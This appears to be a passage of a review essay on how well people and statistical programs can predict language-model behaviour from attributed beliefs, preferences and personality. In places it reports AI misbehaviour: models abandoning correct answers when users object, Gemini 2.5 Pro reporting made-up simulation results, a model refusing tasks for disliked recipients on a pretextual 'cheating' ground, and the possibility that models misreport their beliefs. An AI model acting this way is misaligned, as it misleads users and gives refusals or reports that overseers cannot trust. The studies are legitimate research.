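*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared humans and an AI system on the same task, landing a spaceship in a simple video game. The system was a small network trained only to play this game, not a language model. The 119 participants, all students, played 30 rounds themselves, then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings and guessed whether each would succeed.

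When students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the humans' successful landings and 66% of their failures, compared with 62% and 54% for the AI system. The gap was similar when students didn't know who was flying, so the label "AI" was probably not the cause. The system flew differently from the humans, who usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down. It tended to touch down outside the pad and slide across the ground to it. Students believed they had predicted both equally well.

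A language model learns from human writing, so people might find it easier to predict than this system. Evidence from He and colleagues suggests that people still predicted GPT-4o less accurately than they predicted other people. He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict what other participants would choose. When the decision was how much to give a stranger, the average forecast was 24 tokens and the average gift was 20, whereas the first group had missed GPT-4o's gift by 17 tokens. He and colleagues put little weight on this comparison because the two experiments took place eight months apart with different kinds of participants.

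The second group projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as the first group had projected theirs onto GPT-4o. Projection seems to have produced better predictions of people than of GPT-4o, as simulation theory implies, because people's choices are more similar to each other's than to GPT-4o's.

### Teaching people to predict a model

In the GPT-4o study, people who used AI tools more were no more accurate, and projected their own preferences about as much. Deliberate teaching may work better than ordinary experience with AI. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, gave 20 people a set of exam questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then taught the participants descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked about the same questions again.

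After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures. People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points on average, and those with it by 11. This is the only comparison of novices and more expert people in these experiments, and it shows how much each group improved, not which group predicted better. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. No control group answered twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions a second time.

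An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues used the same lessons and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people got right with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly expect the model to get a question wrong and still not know the answer.

The lessons also caused new mistakes. People's accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, which the lessons mentioned, but fell from 50% to 8% for questions about machine learning. People seem to have applied the lessons to questions they didn't fit.

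As models improve, teaching users a model's weak spots may help them predict a smaller share of its errors. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11%.

These lessons described where GPT-3.5 tended to fail, without attributing a character to it or explaining how it worked. None of the experiments compares predictions made from a psychological description with predictions made from a technical one. The comparison between Morgan and the black box comes closest, but the black-box group learned nothing about how the system worked, so the result shows only that removing human cues can help. Researchers could test the difference directly by telling one group that an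 assistant likes to please and another that its training rewarded agreeable replies, then asking both whether it will withdraw a correct answer about a boiling point.

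## Experiments on whether attributed beliefs predict what a model does

The people who mispredicted GPT-4o may have attributed the wrong preferences to it, or it may have had no preferences that would help predict its behavior. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by using a statistical program to infer the preferences or beliefs that best fit a model's behavior. If even the best-fitting belief fails to predict what the model does, thinking harder about its beliefs won't help users much.

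Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine language models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used some of each model's answers to estimate how strongly it believed something, then used that estimate to predict its other answers.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Each case in the test has one yes-or-no unknown. In the medical cases, the model reads a short patient profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One patient is a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. In other cases, the model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. The remaining cases describe social science experiments, and the unknown is whether the first of two groups gave a higher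 average response than the second. There are 500 cases for each of the three subjects.

Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 prompts about each case. In three of them, the model had to estimate how likely the unknown was, once as a number between 0 and 1, once on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing between five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the decision entirely to the model, and the other 12 added a rule or payoffs.

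The test assumes that all 16 answers depend on a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the answer to the unknown is yes. A program first learns from most of the cases how each kind of answer depends on z. For a new case, it looks at some of the model's answers, works out which values of z would make them likely, and predicts the rest. If a model gives the 70-year-old a 10% chance of kidney disease, z is probably near 0.1. The model should then screen him if the rule is to screen anyone with at least a 5% chance, but not if the rule requires 33%.

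### Why actions have to rise with belief

A single number, z, could predict almost anything if the program could use it freely. For example, 0.4137 could encode one pattern of 16 answers and 0.4138 a completely different one. Such a code would describe the model's behaviour, but z would no longer mean anything like belief.

Smolin and Wilder therefore require every answer to be monotone in z, meaning that as z rises, the model must become more likely to screen the patient and the probabilities it states must rise too. This requirement comes from decision theory. People differ in how much they mind getting wet, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40% shouldn't leave it at home when the chance is 60%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder co-wrote, proves that a version of this holds for a broad class of agents that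 choose roughly in line with their goals, even if their choices are partly random.

When the instructions imply a threshold τ, the probability at which the model should start to act, the formula is:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The parameter α is a general bias towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

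Suppose that z is 0.5 and the model is told to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease, so τ is 1/3. The odds are 1 for z and 1/2 for τ, so their logits differ by log 2, or about 0.69. If α is 0 and β is 2, the right-hand side is 1.39, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a 0.80 probability that the model screens the patient. A model with the same belief and instructions but a β of 0.5 screens the patient with probability 0.59, so its decision is only slightly more predictable than a coin toss.

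With β at 2 and α at −1, a reluctant model screens this patient with probability 0.60, almost the same as the erratic model. But when z is 0.9, the reluctant model screens with probability 0.99 and the erratic one with probability 0.81. An observer therefore needs to see decisions at several levels of belief to tell the two models apart.

### Predicting answers the program has not seen

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder hid all 13 decisions about each new case and predicted them from the three likelihood answers. They then hid the likelihood answers and predicted them from the decisions. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the program ranks two cases in the right order. For instance, if a model screened one patient and not another, the program was right if it had given the first patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores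 1.

The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three subjects, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They became more likely to answer "yes" as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a particular value of z. Giving the program a second hidden number or more flexible curves did not noticeably improve its predictions.

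This program had already seen how the model usually responded to each kind of prompt. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the decisions with a rule or payoffs, and left a whole kind of decision, a whole subject, or both out of the program's training. The program might have to predict bets about werewolves after learning only from other decisions about kidney patients and social science. A rule such as "this model screens older patients" could do well in the first test but wouldn't help predict those bets. The program still inferred z from the model's other answers about the same game. Its predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, accounting for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, but its predictions for weaker models became much worse.

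### Three ways to pose the same decision

The 12 decisions with a rule or payoffs come in matched sets of three. This is one set for the kidney patients:

| Framing | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Error costs | Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

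Someone who wants the best average result should treat all three alike. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. In the other sets, the 2 becomes 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which each model actually began to act. For the strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, this value was close to the instructed threshold in all three framings. Weaker models followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds depended on how the prompt described the decision (a framing effect). They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was described differently. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a risk-averse model might do the same.

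A framing effect makes a model harder to predict, but it needn't mean the model has no belief. If a model always requires more confidence for bets, an observer can learn that and allow for it. People are also sensitive to framing, and we still predict their behavior from their beliefs.

### How much a stated probability reveals

Few users would ask an assistant 16 questions to find out what it believes, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well the program could predict the other 15 answers from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this one number gave over 90% of the predictive performance (concordance above chance) that the program achieved with all the other answers. It was much less predictive for weak models. A user of a strong model can therefore learn a good deal about how sure it is of the boiling point of ethanol by asking for a probability.

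In another test of stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, in four medical tasks. The models could also decline to diagnose. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in 30 of them. If those 30 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 70, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

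In every task, each model's decisions contained some information that its stated probability didn't. For Llama 4 Scout, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reduction was about 5 or 6%. So the stated probability was incomplete but still useful, especially for the stronger models. These tests can't rule out deception, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport its belief and choose actions to match the report.

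### Instances that reason their way to different beliefs

A model's answers to the same question can vary because each instance writes out its own reasoning first. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject, they had the model reason about the unknown five times without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, collecting 25 answers per case.

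About half of the variation in answers within a case came from which line of reasoning the instance followed. For example, if a Werewolf player avoided accusing anyone, one instance might treat this as suspicious and another as mere caution, and each would give a probability that fit its reasoning.

The difference also affected decisions. The program usually predicted an instance's other answers better when it inferred z from answers that shared that instance's reasoning than from answers based on different reasoning about the same case. The other reasoning was still informative, presumably because all the instances had learned the same things in training. Whose belief it is can therefore be partly measured, since an answer depends both on what the model's instances share and on what is specific to one instance. To predict what an assistant will do in a conversation, it is better to ask in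 that same conversation, if possible.

### Breaking the rules of probability

Critics of the belief model often point out that language models state probabilities that can't all be right. For example, a model might give the three possible results of a football match probabilities of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 1.10. Someone could sell the model a ticket on each result at those prices, collect 1.10, and pay out exactly 1 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

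Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found errors like this in GPT-4 and three weaker models. For instance, they asked the models how likely rain and cold were on a random day in England. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. The models broke such rules in much the same way as people do, though larger models broke them less.

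Zhu and Griffiths explain the errors with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but consults it only through a limited number of mental samples. The person then combines the samples with a prior expectation, which in the simplest version is centred on one half. The average report is:

report = [N/(N + 2b)] × θ + b/(N + 2b)

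Here N is the number of samples and b is the strength of the prior. If N is 8 and b is 1, the report is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1, then produce exactly the three football reports above.

Those reports break the rules of probability, but they can still be used to predict the model's decisions because they rise and fall with θ. Suppose the model's decisions follow θ and it has to bet on any result with at least a one-in-three chance. An observer who takes the report of 0.34 at face value will expect a bet on the second result. But if the observer has learned that this model doesn't bet until its report reaches about 0.37, they will correctly expect it to decline. Smolin and Wilder's program can make the same adjustment, because it estimates from past behaviour where each model starts to act.

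The rules of probability also mostly concern how beliefs about different events fit together. An observer predicting whether a model will screen a patient for kidney disease needs its answers about that disease to be consistent, even if its probabilities for other diseases add up to too much. Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's overall probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by how likely the patient was to belong to each group. The models usually did much worse on this than a conventional statistical program. Those whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do better, which is evidence that the two kinds of consistency are separate.

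Some incoherence also comes from comparing different instances. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching certain review scores. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers usually allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Separate instances may settle on different estimates, as in the branching experiment, while a single instance can see its earlier answers and keep to them.

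A user who argues with an assistant also needs to know how it revises its beliefs. Bayes' rule says how far a rational agent should revise a belief given new evidence. Filbry and colleagues found that models which had to answer without reasoning soon deviated from the rule. Recent models that could reason first followed it almost exactly in simple problems. In harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported made-up results until Filbry and colleagues let it run code.

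However, models don't always perform best by following Bayes' rule. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for language models to take in evidence. With some, the models made nearly Bayesian revisions. With others, they seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Following Bayes' rule exactly helps only if the model accurately estimates how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates were often wrong. An observer who expected exactly Bayesian revisions would then mispredict a model that was doing well.

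### Actions that ignore confidence

The fact that models break the rules of probability is therefore weak evidence against the belief model. It would be stronger evidence if their actions didn't depend on their confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One of their experiments closely resembles the conversation about ethanol. After a model answered a question, they told it that the answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed its answer. They estimated its confidence separately, from the probability the network assigned to the answer or from repeated samples. If confidence guides a model's behavior, it should change an answer more readily when its confidence is low. The models did so to a moderate degree. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while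 the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open-weight models. Knowing how confident an assistant is therefore helps a user somewhat in predicting how it will respond to "That's wrong", but how much it helps depends on the assistant.

The models did worse when Pal and colleagues had them bet on future events at market odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market odds imply 90%. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its confidence implied, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side in a majority of cases. The bets were not random, though, because when Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value their winnings, they mostly bet on the same sides.

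Something stable was therefore guiding the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured. It may have been the market odds, which the models saw only when betting and which a sensible forecaster would take into account. Some of the confidence prompts also required a one-word answer, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer. These differences make the betting result weaker evidence against the belief model than it first appears, but they don't fully account for it.

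Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a harder case in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They let models answer difficult exam questions or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a 10-point penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure. With a 100-point penalty, the threshold rises to about 99%.

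The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence on the hardest set of questions was 67%, but when the penalty was 10 points or more, only 26% of its decisions were the best ones given its own confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini would have lost far fewer points if a simple program had used its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, so that confidence contained useful information that the model did not use in its decisions.

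The mechanical rule "it always answers" predicts these decisions better than attributing to the models a belief and a wish to score well. Wang and colleagues suspect that training methods and public rankings partly cause this, because they don't encourage models to consider risk. A defender of the belief model could reply that the models believe they may be wrong but want to answer more than they want to avoid penalties. However, that desire would be an assumption added after the fact.

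Models act on their confidence in some tasks but not others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to take on paid contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. A model that acts on its confidence in one kind of task may therefore not do so in another.

### Longer tasks and mechanical rivals

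Smolin and Wilder tested one-off decisions. In a long conversation or a multi-step task, a model has to keep revising its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' revisions moved further from Bayes' rule over extended interactions, so a belief inferred early on may predict later behavior poorly.

The unknowns were also all binary. One number can represent how strongly a model believes that a patient has kidney disease, but not what it believes about the causes of the French Revolution. Much of what people ask assistants to do, such as planning a holiday or rewriting a letter, doesn't depend on a single yes-or-no fact.

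Smolin and Wilder also did not compare the belief model with a mechanistic one, such as a rule that predicts screening from the patient's age and diabetes, or one that finds a percentage in the language model's written reasoning and compares it with the threshold. They compared it with chance and with each answer's average, which are easy to beat. An ordinary risk calculator with a little random noise would also pass many of their tests, since its outputs would all rise with one number. Few people would say that the calculator believes anything about its patients, although Dennett might grant it a very limited belief, as he does a thermostat.

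The belief model has the advantage that it carried over to Werewolf, where a rule based on age would have to be replaced. But a general rule about the percentages in a language model's reasoning might carry over just as well. To find out, researchers would have to score both on the same decisions, as Orseau and colleagues did with the triangle in the maze.

Most of these prompts also specified what the model should aim for, by giving it a threshold, costs or payoffs. Users normally give no such instructions when they ask an assistant for the boiling point of ethanol, so to predict what it will do, they would need to know what it is aiming for as well as how sure it is.

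## Experiments on goals, preferences and personality

Folk psychology covers an agent's desires and personality as well as its beliefs. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, whether a language model wants anything depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein take some of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. An observer who saw only the first result might infer that the model had learned what a mean offer is like to receive, and wrongly expect GPT-4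 to make higher offers too. Goldstein and Levinstein find such results suggestive of planning but not decisive.

Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more striking. These systems break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say they want to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the user supplies this goal, that each session starts from a blank slate, and that training, company instructions and user instructions all shape behaviour with no clear order of priority. The third point is the most troubling for an observer, who can't tell which influence will determine behaviour when they conflict. The first two matter less, since a builder also gets the plans from a client.

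Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation has its own agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and an instance writing a poem doesn't care about chess. The other is that a model has a single stable goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, and that when it contradicts itself it is saying things it doesn't believe. Under the first reply, knowing what a model wants in one conversation does little to help predict what it wants in the next, whereas under the second, its wants should carry over.

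Goldstein and Levinstein wanted researchers to test how much models' strategies in games change with the prompt. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, using games in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Most models favoured equal splits and showed a stronger dislike of inequality than people do in similar experiments, so an observer would probably call them fair. But when Cook and colleagues reworded the game, for example to mask its social setting, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. This is only moderate evidence that the models' preferences are unstable, since a fair person might also keep the money if nothing in the description suggested that someone else would go without.

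### Fitting preferences to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences contradict each other, as one might expect if a model is a mixture of millions of writers' opinions. They tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

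They then looked for one set of numbers that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. With the same averages but variances of 2, it should choose x only 69% of the time.

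The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%, so their preferences were more consistent than an observer expecting a jumble would have predicted.

Predictions were less accurate when the model could answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so predictions based on the utilities are useful but still often wrong.

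Combining answers from the two orders can also make a model look steadier than a user would find it. A model that always picked the first outcome would appear indifferent between the two. The fitted utilities would describe its answers correctly on average, but the order of the options would predict each answer much better. This matters mainly for small models, because larger ones were more consistent across the two orders.

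The earlier experiments on GPT-4o showed that people who project their own tastes onto a model predict it badly. They may do better by thinking about what most people would want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between pairs of life stories. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this without any special insight into individuals, by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, the model will match a random person 70% of the time, while two random people will match each other only 58% of the time.

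### Asking in a different way

A preference is more useful for prediction if it doesn't depend on how someone asks about it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prices. Someone who would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another should need $50 to accept a swap from the first to the second. Six models' answers about flights, apartments and hotels violated rules like this by large amounts, and no single utility function could reproduce those answers.

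The models were estimating what a described person would pay, so the result is little direct evidence of their own preferences. The test is also harder to pass than one based on forced choices, because the amounts have to add up, so a model could rank the hotels in the same order every time and still fail. Even so, an observer who needs to know how strongly a model prefers one thing to another should be wary of accepting its figures as accurate.

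Studies of models' own values have found similar problems. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Rozen and colleagues that whether a model's values look consistent depends strongly on how the model is asked. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence both for and against consistency. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that most had no unified set of preferences, while Lee and colleagues found that value orientations stayed stable even when prompts gave the model very different personas. These studies asked about different things, so a model may well have settled views on some subjects and none on others.

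Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the two by asking models about a general preference and then giving them varied concrete cases. One case offered a choice between a treatment that saves 100 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving 300. They also reworded the first option to see whether the choice changed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* describes the gap they found between stated and revealed preferences as substantial. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forced choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's, and an observer who believed the denial would mispredict its choices.

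A choice depends on both beliefs and preferences, so inferring either from the choice requires measuring the other. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely the possible outcomes are and what it would do, then work out which weighting of the possible errors best explains its decisions. Suppose a model says that missing a sick patient is three times as bad as screening a healthy one. It should then screen anyone with at least a 25% chance of disease. If it actually screens everyone above 10%, its choices imply that a missed case is nine times as bad. An observer who relied on the stated ratio would wrongly predict that the model would not screen a patient with a 15% chance of disease.

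### Whether preferences work as motives

Besides choosing what they want from a list, people usually recommend it to others and work harder to get it. Slama and colleagues tested five frontier models for these behaviours, using 72 possible recipients of donations. They first had each model compare every pair of recipients, and separately had it rank 36 of them by preference. The ranking from the comparisons closely matched the direct ranking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then started new conversations and asked the models for help as a user would.

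When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations followed their own preferences very closely (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). All five models also more often refused to give advice when they liked the recipients less. Since Slama and colleagues had measured the preferences in separate conversations, these results count against the idea that each conversation has a separate agent with unrelated wants. However, asking for advice on donations is close to asking for a preference, and the user acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

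The models' preferences had a less clear effect on effort. In this test, the user said that each correct answer to a reading question would help them win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The largest effect was a rise in accuracy from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

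One of the models also refused the reading questions more often when the money would go to a recipient it liked less. In those cases it was more likely to say that answering would be cheating. Someone who took this reason at face value would have expected it to refuse just as often for a recipient it liked.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave models more room to vary their effort. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the strongest available. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted utilities to forced choices, here about policies and about saving people or animals. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Some rankings were what most people would expect. For example, the models preferred saving elephants to saving cockroaches, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment.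 But the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

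The models did not do measurably better work for outcomes they ranked higher, although an observer who treated the rankings as desires would expect them to. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than when offered nothing.

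The models could have done better work than they did. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea saying that the competition was important and the model needed to perform well, the new entries won 77% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, and those entries won 61% of the time. This makes the result more meaningful, because models already doing their best might have done equally good work for any sponsor, as a translator who takes pride in the job might. The models also hadn't simply ignored the sponsor, because they did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman picked.

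The effect of the plea also shows how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that a user has given it. The original prompt already described a competition, so an observer who thought the models wanted to win would have expected them to try hard already, and the plea to change little. Models also didn't make full use of their abilities in the block-stacking experiment by Everitt and colleagues, though encouragement helped less there. Some of the improvement in writing may be superficial, because the plea made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. The plea helped least with translation, where the improved versions won 62% of the time.

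A desire to please the user, which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest as a stable goal, explains some of this. A model with that desire would respond to a user's plea and wouldn't care which outcome the sponsor funded. But it would also have guessed, without a plea, that someone entering a competition wants to win. A mechanical rule, that models write better when the prompt demands better writing, predicts the plea's effect without this difficulty. Slama and colleagues suggest that the effects in their experiment may be weak because training to be helpful suppresses the preferences, or because the preferences are only associations learned from text and never motivated the model. If training suppresses them, they could reappear where it has less influence, so we can't assume they are harmless everywhere.

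### What a personality score predicts

People also use character to predict what others will do. Psychologists measure character with questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion". The best-known questionnaires score five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to. One test of validity is whether the scores predict what people do.

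A personality questionnaire that is valid for people may not be valid for language models. A person can answer from memories of how they have behaved. A new instance of a model has no such memories, but the model was trained on a lot of text about personality, probably including the questionnaires themselves. The model could therefore answer like a calm, agreeable person whether or not it behaves like one.

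*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) found that post-training makes models' self-reported personality scores more reliable. Post-trained models scored higher than base models on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five scores varied about 40% less across repetitions of the questions. Their self-reported traits also correlated much as people's do. For instance, models that scored higher on conscientiousness also scored higher on self-control.

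To test validity, Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks that psychologists use with people. In one, the model was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion to test whether it would change its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

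Someone who trusted the questionnaire would expect a model that scores high on agreeableness to give way to the user more often, as agreeable people do. Overall, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce. The largest models looked somewhat better. The direction matched that found in people 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, which was clearly above chance, and 68% of the time for GPT-4o, which was not.

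Han and colleagues also told models to take on an agreeable personality. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they gave way to users hardly any more often. Telling an assistant to be less agreeable is therefore unlikely to do much to make it defend a correct boiling point, even if it then describes itself as stubborn. These models didn't reason before answering, so newer ones may differ.

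*Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) tested 25 models on a task closer to what assistants do. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into everyday situations in which a user needs advice, each with one option that expresses a trait and one that goes against it. They compared the models' advice with their descriptions of how they generally advise. Models often reported little impulsiveness but leaned towards impulsive advice, such as seizing an opportunity before checking the practical details.

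The same test shows when an observer can predict a model by asking what people would do. Ten people said which action they preferred in each situation. When all ten agreed, the largest models almost always gave the same advice. When only eight or nine agreed, the models sided with the majority a little over 80% of the time. The models were more likely than people to favour emotional openness at work, and to favour keeping the peace over standing one's ground. When people were evenly divided, each model still strongly favoured one action, but different models favoured different actions. An observer can't predict that choice by imagining a typical person, but could do so by looking at how that model has advised others.

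### Asking a model to predict itself

Asking a friend what they will do often works better than guessing, because they know things about themselves that others can't see. To test whether a language model has a similar advantage, researchers have to compare its forecast of its own behavior with one made by someone who has only seen how models behave. *Strangers to Themselves* found no such advantage in predicting whether a model will abandon correct answers under pressure.

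The Big Five may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions only weakly, and stated intentions to do a specific thing predict them better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 frontier models about their intentions to do exactly what a task would measure. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, but stated intentions predicted most kinds of behaviour about as well as they do in people when the question and the task were in the same conversation.

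This success may not come from self-knowledge, because a model that has just written that it will stand by its answers can read that statement when the user objects, and may act to match it. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the question and the task in separate conversations, the self-descriptions lost most of their predictive power. They kept some power to predict social bias, which training shapes and the immediate prompt affects less, but little to predict whether a model would give way to users. Assigning the models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match them.

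A user who wants to know whether an assistant will defend its figure for ethanol's boiling point can therefore ask before objecting, preferably in the same conversation. Asking may change what the assistant does, because its promise to defend the figure becomes part of the text it works from. That may help a user who only wants the correct boiling point. But a developer who wants to know how the assistant treats users who never ask will learn more by objecting to correct answers in many fresh conversations and counting how often the assistant abandons them.

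## Training experiments: does character predict how a model generalises?

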